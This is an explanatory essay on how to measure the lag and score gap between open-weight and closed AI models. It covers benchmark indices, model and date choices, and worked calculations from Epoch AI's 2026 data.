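# Steady or sudden catch-up: measuring the gap between open-weight and closed AI models

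## What the gap is and why its shape matters

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to input. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines, train it further and share it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The best closed models have so far stayed ahead of the best open-weight ones on most general measures. Researchers, companies and governments have tried to estimate how far ahead, but their estimates differ on whether the gap is shrinking.

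An open-weight release shares less than an open-source one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that in science and software, open source traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public, so that others can rebuild the work from scratch. Few AI releases meet that standard. In Mozilla's recurring survey, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases comes with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This hardly matters for measuring the gap, because the weights alone are enough to let other people use a model's abilities.

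Most of the leading closed models come from three US companies: OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, mainly from Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). Amazon, Meta and the French company Mistral have also published weights. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Chinese labs are more likely than US labs to release models openly. Comparing open with closed models is therefore largely a comparison of China with the United States, though not entirely, because some companies release both kinds. The research group Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) as having open weights and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) as available only through Alibaba's service.

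### Two staircases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, so several groups combine scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI publishes one such number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes others.

The open frontier is the best score that any open-weight model has reached by a given date, and the closed frontier is the same measure for closed models. A release that scores above every earlier model of its kind raises the frontier in a step and is called a frontier-setting release. Any other release leaves the frontier level, so it never falls.

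On a chart of score against date, each frontier is a staircase that stays flat between frontier-setting releases and steps up on the day of each one. The closed staircase lies above the open one and to its left. On any given day, the score gap is the vertical distance, in points, from the open staircase up to the closed one. The lag is the horizontal distance from the open staircase back to the closed one, which is the time since the closed frontier first reached the open frontier's score on that day.

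*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) draws this chart with real data from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score gap of 31 points. The lag was 93 days, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It grew by 29 days because no open-weight model beat Kimi's score in the 29 days that followed. It therefore helps to have a separate name, the lag at release, for the lag on the day an open frontier-setting model's weights become public.

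The score gap and the lag need not move together. A stronger closed model widens the score gap at once but doesn't change the lag, which grows by a day each day until a stronger open model comes out. Points are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at 8 ECI points, which it explained as about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Months are easier to grasp, which is probably why most published estimates use them, but the lag can be short even when the best closed model has just moved far ahead in score. In a snapshot from June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the open-weight GLM-5.2 to a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored another nine points higher.

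### Four possible histories

The lag grows between open releases no matter what anyone does, so its long-run direction is easier to see by comparing the lag at each release. The example below uses invented lags for five consecutive frontier-setting open releases.

- Continuous catch-up: the lag at release falls at a roughly steady rate, for example from 13 months to 11, 9, 7 and 5.
- Periodic compression: the gap closes in separate episodes, between which it stays or widens. The lags might be 11, 11, 11, 6 and 6 months.
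- A constant lag: 9 months every time. Open developers advance as fast as closed ones and get no nearer.
- Cycles: the lag widens and closes again without settling anywhere, as in 7, 12, 7, 12 and 7 months.

The lag averages nine months in all four histories, so even a careful estimate of the average can't distinguish them. A single impressive release can't either. The lag drops by five months between the third and fourth releases in the second history, and by the same amount between the fourth and fifth in the last one. The two histories differ in whether the gain lasts, which nobody can know on the day of the release.

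Versions of these histories appear in published commentary. Epoch AI's topic page *Open-weight models* describes open models as "getting closer to matching" the most capable proprietary systems. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, sees "a repeating cycle" in which closed models pull ahead and open ones catch up. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle".

### Who needs to know the shape

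The lag gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, those options are permanently lost. Defenders with access to the best closed systems therefore have a limited time before similar abilities might be available to anyone without the same safeguards. AISI put that time at four to seven months for cyber capabilities in mid-2026.

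Suppose the lag falls in sudden drops, but a defender has averaged many of them into a steady decline of one month per release. The last lag was 11 months, so the defender plans for 10, but the next drop leaves only 6. Work scheduled for the final four months will be late. Between drops, the same estimate does less harm because it makes the lag look slightly shorter than it is, and the defender finishes early. The mistake therefore does the most harm at the releases that matter most. A defender who expected sudden drops would do the urgent work first.

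Governments have to decide when to act. In August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary scheme to vet the top US closed models for cybersecurity risks while exempting open-weight ones, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might still face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability. That provision is sensible if officials can see the breakthrough coming. Under continuous catch-up they more or less could, because each release would be a little closer to the closed models than the last, leaving time to revise the exemption. In an episode of sudden catch-up, the first public sign may be the release itself, after which nobody can recall the weights.

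A government can also make the opposite mistake and treat a single episode as the start of a trend. In July 2026 the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly revived a push inside the Trump administration to ban Chinese models (Uko 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. There may be good arguments for or against such a ban that don't depend on the trend, but a restriction based on a forecast of parity would remain without its original justification if the lag then stopped falling. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The choice was still open at the end of the year.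 *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) discussed how a licensing regime for weights should protect free speech, and a software trade group was asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

A forecaster who fits a straight line to the lag can easily get a precise date for catch-up with very little evidence behind it. For the invented lags of 11, 11, 11, 6 and 6 months, the line falls by a month and a half per release and reaches zero at the ninth, even though the lag did not change between the fourth release and the fifth. Around June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line of best fit through the real lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, and it reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, was half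 joking, and went on to show that the average lag across 18 benchmarks was almost flat. When the day came, Raschka found the 93-day lag described above. This doesn't prove that the lag moves in episodes, because the two used different indices and a line can miss for many reasons.

### A few dozen dated releases

These mistakes are harder to avoid because the gap, unlike a temperature, can't be measured afresh at any hour. Each frontier changes only when a developer publishes a model that beats every earlier one of its kind, and a daily chart hides the fact that there is nothing new to observe between those releases. Epoch AI computed its average for early 2026 day by day, over the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May, but those are not 148 separate pieces of evidence, because on nearly all of them neither frontier had changed since the day before.

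The record contains only a few dozen releases, and any particular argument usually rests on fewer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) covers the eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and includes seven models in total, open and closed. Testing the same models on more benchmarks gives a better estimate of how large each jump in capability was, but it doesn't increase the number of jumps observed. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, or six or seven per benchmark.

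Releases also tend to cluster, because a handful of companies make them and watch each other's launches. Tunguz lists three announcements of large open models within five days in July 2026, from Thinking Machines, Moonshot and Alibaba. If the strongest of the three comes first, the best open-weight performance may rise only once that week.

The record is too short to distinguish a lasting drop in the gap from the narrowing half of a cycle. AISI's mid-2026 result showed a shorter lag than it had measured in 2025, but the newer figure came from two open-weight models, and AISI wrote that it was uncertain whether the gap would change in future. Semafor reported the finding in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That may turn out to be right, but checking it will take the next few frontier-setting releases, which can be slow to come. Moonshot announced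 Kimi K3 in the middle of July 2026 and published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November.

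## Choosing the scale, the models and the dates

Calculating a lag requires choosing a scale for scoring the models, which models to include and a date for each one. There are so few releases that a single wrong score or date can change the apparent history of the gap. A poor choice may only shift the level of the gap, by adding about the same amount to every lag. An error that grows or shrinks over the years does more harm because it tilts the trend. A poor choice can also create a false jump, a sudden change in the gap on a day when no developer released anything.

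Suppose the true lag is nine months at each of five releases. If the measurement error is the same each time, an analyst might get 11 months at every release, and the lag would still look constant. If the error grows steadily, the estimates might be 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 months, which looks like continuous catch-up. If the error appears only from the fourth release, they might be 9, 9, 9, 5 and 5 months, which looks like periodic compression.

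### One scale from many benchmarks

Hardly any benchmark is both easy enough to separate the models of 2023 and hard enough to separate those of 2026. ECI addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing, but the method can still compare the models because many have scores on several benchmarks. If models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one did much worse on the new one, the new one must be harder, and the method adjusts for that when rating a model tested only on the new one.

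Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has an ability C, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It makes no assumption about how ability relates to release date, so the method doesn't smooth away a real jump.

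The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The essay *General capability* objects that the size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a much bigger problem for the score gap than for the lag, which depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching the top half of the scale, for example, would not change which closed model first reached the open model's level.

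A ranking can therefore stay stable while the trend in points changes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality, then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning their questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price trend, originally a fall of 0.73 log points a year, shifted by 0.49. Zhu measured prices, not the open-weight gap, but a trend in the score gap depends on the same spacing between models.

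Epoch AI also publishes a 90% uncertainty interval around each ECI score, and recently changed how it calculates these intervals. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the change was made to justify the uncertainty better and to allow direct comparisons between models. Direct comparison is useful because an error in a shared benchmark shifts many models' scores at once, so two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is very probably better.

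A small error in a model's score can cause a large error in the estimated lag. The scores that Epoch AI published with its early-2026 estimate were calculated with the older method. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which put it between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro came out 103 days after GPT-5. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have been matched with GPT-5, and the lag could have been up to 103 days longer.

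The interval doesn't capture all of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice matters. Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 22 points above it. A model's other results dilute the effect, but it is largest for the strongest models, which set the closed frontier.

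The newest scores are also the least settled. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so old scores can shift slightly even for models with no new results. An analyst who adds this month's scores to a spreadsheet saved in the spring mixes two scales and may create a small false jump. Downloading the whole history again avoids this.

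### An index whose tests change

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Version 5 is a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each making up a quarter of the score. The company runs every model under the same conditions, which removes much of the noise that comes from combining different people's results. But the index is a poor historical record, because the company replaces tests that have become too easy so that buyers can tell current models apart.

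When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index from version 4.3 to version 5 on 27 October, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests and weights caused this false jump. Two tests new to the index contribute nearly 7 of the 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions weighted at 10%, and by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks weighted at 15%. But Kimi beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both the 3-point and the 12-point gap are averages over a particular choice of tests, so neither is the true gap.

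The versions can change quickly. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists version 4.2 on 4 September 2026 and version 4.3 three days later. Combining scores from different versions can distort both the closed frontier and the lag. In yaroslavvb's June snapshot, which used version 4.1, Claude Fable 5 led with 60 points. The leader in October had 58, so the closed frontier would seem to have fallen, which by definition it can't. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that GPT-5.2 led with 51 points when version 4.0 came out in January. GLM-5.2 also scored 51 in June, but on version 4.1. Matching the two gives a lag of about six months, against 3.4 months when one version is used for both open and closed models.

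Applying a single version to every model, as yaroslavvb did, removes the false jumps but makes the early years unreliable. Models from 2023 all score near the floor on version 4.1's hard tests, so their order is mostly noise. The small model Solar Mini scored above stronger open models of its time, such as Mixtral 8×7B and Llama-2-70B, and yaroslavvb had to remove it by hand. Noise in the early scores can tilt a fitted line either way. Version 5 can't be applied to the whole period, because Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models. The website Globaia, which charts the race from 2023 onwards, therefore switched to ECI in November.

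Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index v1, which is meant to track models over time, on the same day as version 5. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate across the company's own tests. It therefore has ECI's main advantage, a common scale for models that took different tests, and one company runs all the tests consistently. Raschka chose it over the Intelligence Index for this reason. The two indices have similar names and the same publisher, so it's worth checking which one a chart uses.

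### Single benchmarks and their limits

A single benchmark needs no statistical model, and anyone can read the questions or at least a description of them. But it can distinguish models only over a limited range of ability, and within that range it can make a constant gap look like catch-up. On ARC-AGI, a model at 140 ECI points should score about 25% and one at 150 about 72%, a gap of 47 percentage points. Once both have improved to 164 and 174, the formula predicts about 98% and just under 100%. The gap is then less than 2 percentage points, although the models are still 10 ECI points apart. This effect, called saturation, biases the trend towards catch-up on every benchmark that stays in use long enough.

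The lag is affected differently, because near a benchmark's ceiling, luck strongly influences which closed model an open one appears to match. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple version of the ECI formula to estimate how precisely one score measures a model's general ability. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, determines ECI to within about 0.75 points either way, while at 95% the margin is 4 points. The essay describes its curves as rough, especially near the ends, but the principle that precision falls near the ceiling is sound.

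*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues for changing benchmarks on purpose. It divides the record into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses tests suited to each. This keeps every test in its useful range but makes eras harder to compare. The study sets the best result in each era to 100, so 12 points in one era isn't the same amount of ability as 12 points in another. It also starts each era when a closed developer has jumped ahead and brings in harder tests at the same moment, so the design itself builds in some widening of the gap at the start of an era.

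Another problem is that public test questions can end up in training data. Even without a leak, a developer can train towards the test by building many practice environments that closely mimic its tasks, as Cloutier and colleagues describe. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight developers do it more aggressively, in which case public tests understate the gap. Measured lags are longer on private tests than on public ones. If the advantage on public tests stays the same from year to year, it changes the level of the measured lag but not its trend. If developers get better at training towards tests, or questions spread further the longer they are online, the lag appears to fall faster than it does.

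Moving to private tests can also create a jump in the measured gap. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index is the first to put most of its weight (60%) on tests with private questions or held-out answers. That may be part of the reason open models fell back, but the subjects and difficulty changed on the same day, so we can't tell from the announcement how much of the drop came from the private tests.

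Scores that developers report for their own models are the least comparable. A company can choose which results to publish, and can use favourable settings or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. To reduce this problem, Epoch AI runs tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It still relies on developers' reports for a set of older benchmarks, so any exaggeration is concentrated in the early part of the record, where it can distort the trend in the gap. The direction of the distortion depends on whether open or closed developers exaggerated more at the time.

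Independent testing still has biases, though smaller ones. Artificial Analysis uses AI models to judge AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, using panels of three judges reduces favouritism towards a judge's own family of models. But all the judges are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If they all give higher scores to work like their own, the gap will look slightly wider than it is.

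### Which models count

The same model can have several scores, because many current models let the user set how much effort goes into a problem. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at the lowest setting and 58 at the highest. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between open and closed models on the same index. The highest setting also costs about ten times as much per task. Progress Index charts use each model's best setting, which is a reasonable rule for a frontier. Someone interested in what people can afford might prefer to compare models at equal cost, but switching rules partway through would create a false jump.

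Licences also affect which models count as open. Epoch AI labels the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking "restricted use" and those of Kimi K2.5 "unrestricted". Anyone can download both, so both belong on the open frontier, but a dataset limited to permissive licences would leave out Kimi K2 Thinking and might date the frontier's next advance too late.

Models can also be missing because nobody has tested them enough. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The lag looks too short if the first closed model to reach a given level is missing, and too long if the first open one is. A missing model affects only the data for releases around it, so its effect looks more like a temporary change in the lag than a trend.

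Open models have a further disadvantage, because their scores depend on who runs them. Testers with private questions often use a model hosted by another company to avoid sending the questions to the developer's servers. Epoch AI's data, for example, lists runs of Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks and of GLM-4.7 on Together, two hosting companies. A faulty setup at the host can lower the score without anyone noticing, which overstates the gap. If the host fixes the fault between two tests, the open model seems to improve suddenly. Cloutier and colleagues took care to run open models with the software and hardware in use at release and the settings their developers recommended.

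The first model to pass a threshold has probably scored above its own average by chance. Suppose several models each average 49%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. Each has a 31% chance of scoring 50% or more on a single run. If testers try two of them, the chance that at least one reaches 50% is 52%, and with six it's 89%. This affects open and closed models alike, but many benchmarks test more closed ones, so the closed frontier tends to cross too early, which makes the measured lag too long. Averaging over many tests weakens the effect, but it can still bias the trend if the balance of open and closed models tested changes over time.

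Models that closed developers have trained but not released are the hardest to deal with. Raschka's chart uses only publicly available models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that training of Mythos, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at first, ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released the related model Fable.

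They cite these figures against the idea that recent lags look short only because closed developers now spend longer on safety testing. The figures do count against it, though weakly, since there are only two of them and one is an assumption. They are no answer to a worry about the level. Open developers hold models back as well, so the distance between finished models is

lag between releases + closed holding time − open holding time

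The distance is 204 days if the release lag is 120 days, the closed holding time is 114 and the open holding time is 30. Changes in holding time can also produce a trend in the release lag. If the closed holding time fell from 218 to 114 days and nothing else changed, the release lag would grow by 104 days, even though open developers had not fallen further behind.

Whether to count held-back models depends on the question. A study of how long the public waits for an open version of something it can already use should leave them out. A comparison of developers' technical skill would ideally include them, but most of the dates would be guesses.

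### Which day counts

A model can have different dates for its announcement, limited preview, paid release and, if it is open, the release of its weights. Using an earlier date for a closed model makes the measured lag longer, and using an earlier date for an open model makes it shorter.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was available in October 2026, before its weights were. Artificial Analysis published its score on 27 October with the note "weights not yet released", and the weights followed on 4 November. Raschka's lag of 64 days, counted to 4 November, dates the matching closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, to 1 September. The lag is 56 days if counted to 27 October. The choice of date changes the lag by only eight days, but it has a much larger effect on the score gap. On 27 October Kimi trailed the leader by 12 points, while the best models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, trailed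 by 26.

A closed model's announcement and release can be months apart. Epoch AI's data has two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024, when the company announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers got access. Using the announcement date adds 117 days to the lag of every open model matched to o3. When a later open model overtakes o3 and is matched to a different closed model, those extra days disappear, which would look like sudden catch-up. The December date is also weaker because the score belongs to the version OpenAI released in April, and the December version may have performed differently.

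The same mistake can happen with updated versions of a model. Epoch AI's data gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o a publication date of May 2024, when the original GPT-4o was released. Anyone who uses that date for the November version's score places the score 191 days too early.

| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Score published, 27 October 2026 | Weights public, 4 November 2026 | 8 days |
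| Mythos and Fable (closed) | Training ends, mid-February 2026 (assumed) | Fable released, June 2026 | 114 days |
| o3 (closed) | Announced, 20 December 2024 | Customer access, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| GPT-4o, November version (closed) | Original GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | This version, 20 November 2024 | 191 days |
| GPT-4 (closed) | Training ends, 2022 | Released, March 2023 | 218 days |

For most purposes, the best dates to compare are the day customers could first use the closed model and the day anyone could download the open one. Each is the day the model became available in the way that defines its group. A buyer willing to use Kimi through Moonshot's own service could reasonably use the earlier date, when the model became available there. Either rule is fine if it applies to every model. Using announcement dates for old models and access dates for new ones can tilt the trend or create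 a jump where the rule changes.

### Checking someone else's dataset

- Do all the scores come from one version of one index, downloaded at one time? If not, compare the dates of any jumps with the dates of the version changes.
- Do the earliest or latest models bunch together near 0% or 100%? If so, don't rely on their order.
- How much of the scale rests on private tests, and has that share changed?
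- Who ran the tests, with what effort settings, and on whose servers did the open models run?
- Which strong models are missing because nobody tested them or because the developer held them back?
- What event does each date refer to, and does it belong to the same version of the model as the score?
- Does the conclusion hold if the latest open model scores two points lower, or if one closed model's date moves by four months?

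## Calculating the gap from a list of releases

Once an analyst has chosen a scale, a set of models and a rule for dates, they have a list of releases, each with a date and a score. To find the open and closed frontiers, they go through the list once in date order and keep only the releases that scored higher than every earlier release of the same kind. Of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 raised the open frontier.

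### Four measures

The score gap needs only the two frontiers on a single day:

score gap = closed frontier's score − open frontier's score

The lag needs the history of the closed frontier as well:

lag = today's date − first date on which a closed model reached the open frontier's score

You can calculate the gap by hand by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the best open-weight model so far, then counting the days since that closed model came out. Doing this on the day an open-weight model sets a new high score for open models gives the lag at release.

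An average over a period uses the lag on every day:

average lag = sum of the daily lags ÷ number of days

Between open frontier-setting releases, the lag grows by one day each day, so its average over that period is the midpoint of its first and last values. This average includes the waiting time between releases, which the lag at release leaves out.

The threshold method starts from scores instead of days. The analyst picks a set of scores in advance, such as every whole point on ECI or every five percentage points on a benchmark. For each one, a clock starts when a closed model first reaches it and stops when an open-weight model does:

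wait for a score = date of the first open-weight model to reach it − date of the first closed model to reach it

A single strong open release can end the wait for an open model to reach several different scores. The wait for its exact score equals its lag at release, but the waits for lower scores can be longer because closed models may have passed those scores earlier. A threshold study can therefore report a longer gap than a study of lags at release, even with identical data.

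### Looking for missing models first

Epoch AI published a table of ECI scores with its May 2026 study of the gap, and the table is complete enough to try all four measures on. The rows without a score or label are worth checking before calculating anything, because a missing model can change a lag by months.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, has no score in the table, but this doesn't affect the lag. In a later table, which covers models up to August 2026, Epoch AI scored it at 149.24, below the 151.00 of Kimi K2.6, which had come out four days earlier. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro isn't in the May table either, although the newsletter Interconnects described it as about level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. It could have changed the lag only if it had come out before Kimi K2.6 or scored well above it.

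The table has a score for GLM-5.1, but the model's entry in the openness column is blank. Anyone who filters for "open weights" will exclude it without noticing.

Some closed models lack scores too, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025. If it was good enough to match Kimi K2.6, Kimi's lag at release was 262 days, not the 153 calculated below. The table can't rule this out, so the results below cover only the models that Epoch AI scored.

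### Three releases in early 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and it scored 148.22. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5, which scored 150.00 and came out on 7 August 2025. The lag at release was therefore 173 days.

GLM-5.1 followed on 7 April with a score of 149.94. It was clearly better than Kimi K2.5 but scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, so GPT-5 was still the first closed model to reach that level. The release therefore didn't shorten the lag, which was 243 days, one day more than the day before.

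On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, passing both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro's score of 150.21 from 7 October 2025. The next closed model up was Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.45 on 18 November 2025, so the lag fell to 153 days.

The first two of the three lags, 173, 243 and 153 days, depend on tiny differences in score, so they are weak evidence that open developers slipped back by more than two months and then caught up suddenly. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been 182 days, measured to GPT-5 Pro, instead of 243. If it had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have passed GPT-5 Pro as well, and its lag would have been 140 days. Kimi K2.5 beat OpenAI's o3-pro, released on 10 June 2025, by only 0.09 points. Without that margin, its lag would have been 231 days instead of 173.

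The scores are nowhere near that precise. The 90% intervals in the May table are about ten points wide for all three models, and the 0.06-point difference that decided GLM-5.1's lag is less than a hundredth of that. The intervals probably overstate the uncertainty about differences between models a little, because the models share some of the error. For example, GPT-5 has an 11-point interval even though its score is 150 by definition. But no plausible correction for this would make a difference of 0.06 points meaningful.

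The later table revises the estimates slightly and puts GLM-5.1 at 150.85, above GPT-5 Pro. Its intervals for these three models are only about three points wide. The lags at release become 173, 140 and 153 days, so the slip disappears and the sudden drop comes at GLM-5.1's release instead of Kimi K2.6's. In both tables, the lag fell by about 100 days in a single step in April 2026, and it was 20 days shorter at Kimi K2.6's release than at Kimi K2.5's.

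### The same months, day by day

The daily average is less sensitive to such accidents. Epoch AI's study period ran from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the best open-weight model at the start was DeepSeek-V3.2. The May table divides the lag into four stretches.

| Stretch in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model at its level | Days | Lag, first to last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3 (147.27), 16 April 2025 | 26 | 260–285 |
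| 27 January–6 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5 (150.00), 7 August 2025 | 70 | 173–242 |
| 7–19 April | GLM-5.1 (149.94) | GPT-5 (150.00), 7 August 2025 | 13 | 243–255 |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), 18 November 2025 | 39 | 153–191 |

The midpoints of the four stretches are 272.5, 207.5, 249 and 172 days. Weighting each by the length of its stretch gives an average lag of 213 days, or 7.0 months. The average of the three lags at release is 190 days, because it leaves out the growth between releases and the long lag in January.

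Using the later score for GLM-5.1 shortens its lag at release by 103 days but lowers the daily average only from 213 to 204 days. Dropping GLM-5.1, as the filter for open weights would, leaves the average at 213 days because Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 match the same closed model.

The score gap also changes in steps as new models come out. It was 7.7 points on 1 January and fell to 6.0 after the release of Kimi K2.5. Three rounds of closed releases then widened it to 9.5 points by 5 March, before GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 brought it down to 6.1. On 23 April GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 7.8, where it stayed. The average over all 148 days is 8.06 points.

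The average gap in points can be used to check the average gap in months. According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 8.06 points equals 6.9 months, close to the 7.0 months counted directly. A large difference would usually point to a wrong date or a missing model.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

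An analyst can plot a lag at either of two dates. GPT-5 passed 149 points in August 2025, and GLM-5.1 did so in April 2026, 243 days later. Plotting this lag at April 2026 gives the backward-looking view, which shows how long ago closed models first reached the level that open-weight models have just reached. Plotting it at August 2025 gives the forward-looking view, which shows how long a new closed capability takes to become available in an open-weight model.

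A defender who has just seen a dangerous ability in a closed model wants the forward-looking answer, which is how long open-weight models will take to catch up. That answer isn't available for the newest closed models because open-weight models haven't caught up with them yet. Statisticians call such a wait censored, meaning that its final length is unknown but is at least as long as the time that has already passed. The threshold method makes these cases easy to see. The table below applies it to every whole ECI point from 147 to 159, using the May scores and stopping on 28 May 2026.

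| ECI score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 286 |
| 148 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 231 |
| 149 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 243 |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 256 |
| 151 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 153 |
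| 152 and 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | None yet | More than 191 |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | None yet | More than 168 |
| 155 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | None yet | More than 112 |
| 156 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | None yet | More than 98 |
| 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | None yet | More than 84 |
| 158 and 159 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | None yet | More than 35 |

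Suppose an analyst deletes the rows without an open-weight model and plots the remaining waits by start date. The four that began between April and August 2025 average 254 days, and the only one that began later lasted 153. Open developers would appear to have suddenly become about 100 days faster.

Most of that improvement comes from deleting the unfinished waits. A wait that started in November 2025 could only be in the finished group if it was short, since a wait of 254 days would have run until the end of July 2026. The waits for an open-weight model to reach 151, 152 and 153 points all started on the same day, with Gemini 3 Pro. The analyst kept the wait for 151, which ended after 153 days, and deleted the other two, which were unfinished after 191 days. In Epoch AI's later table, the first open-weight model to reach 152 was GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, after 210 days.

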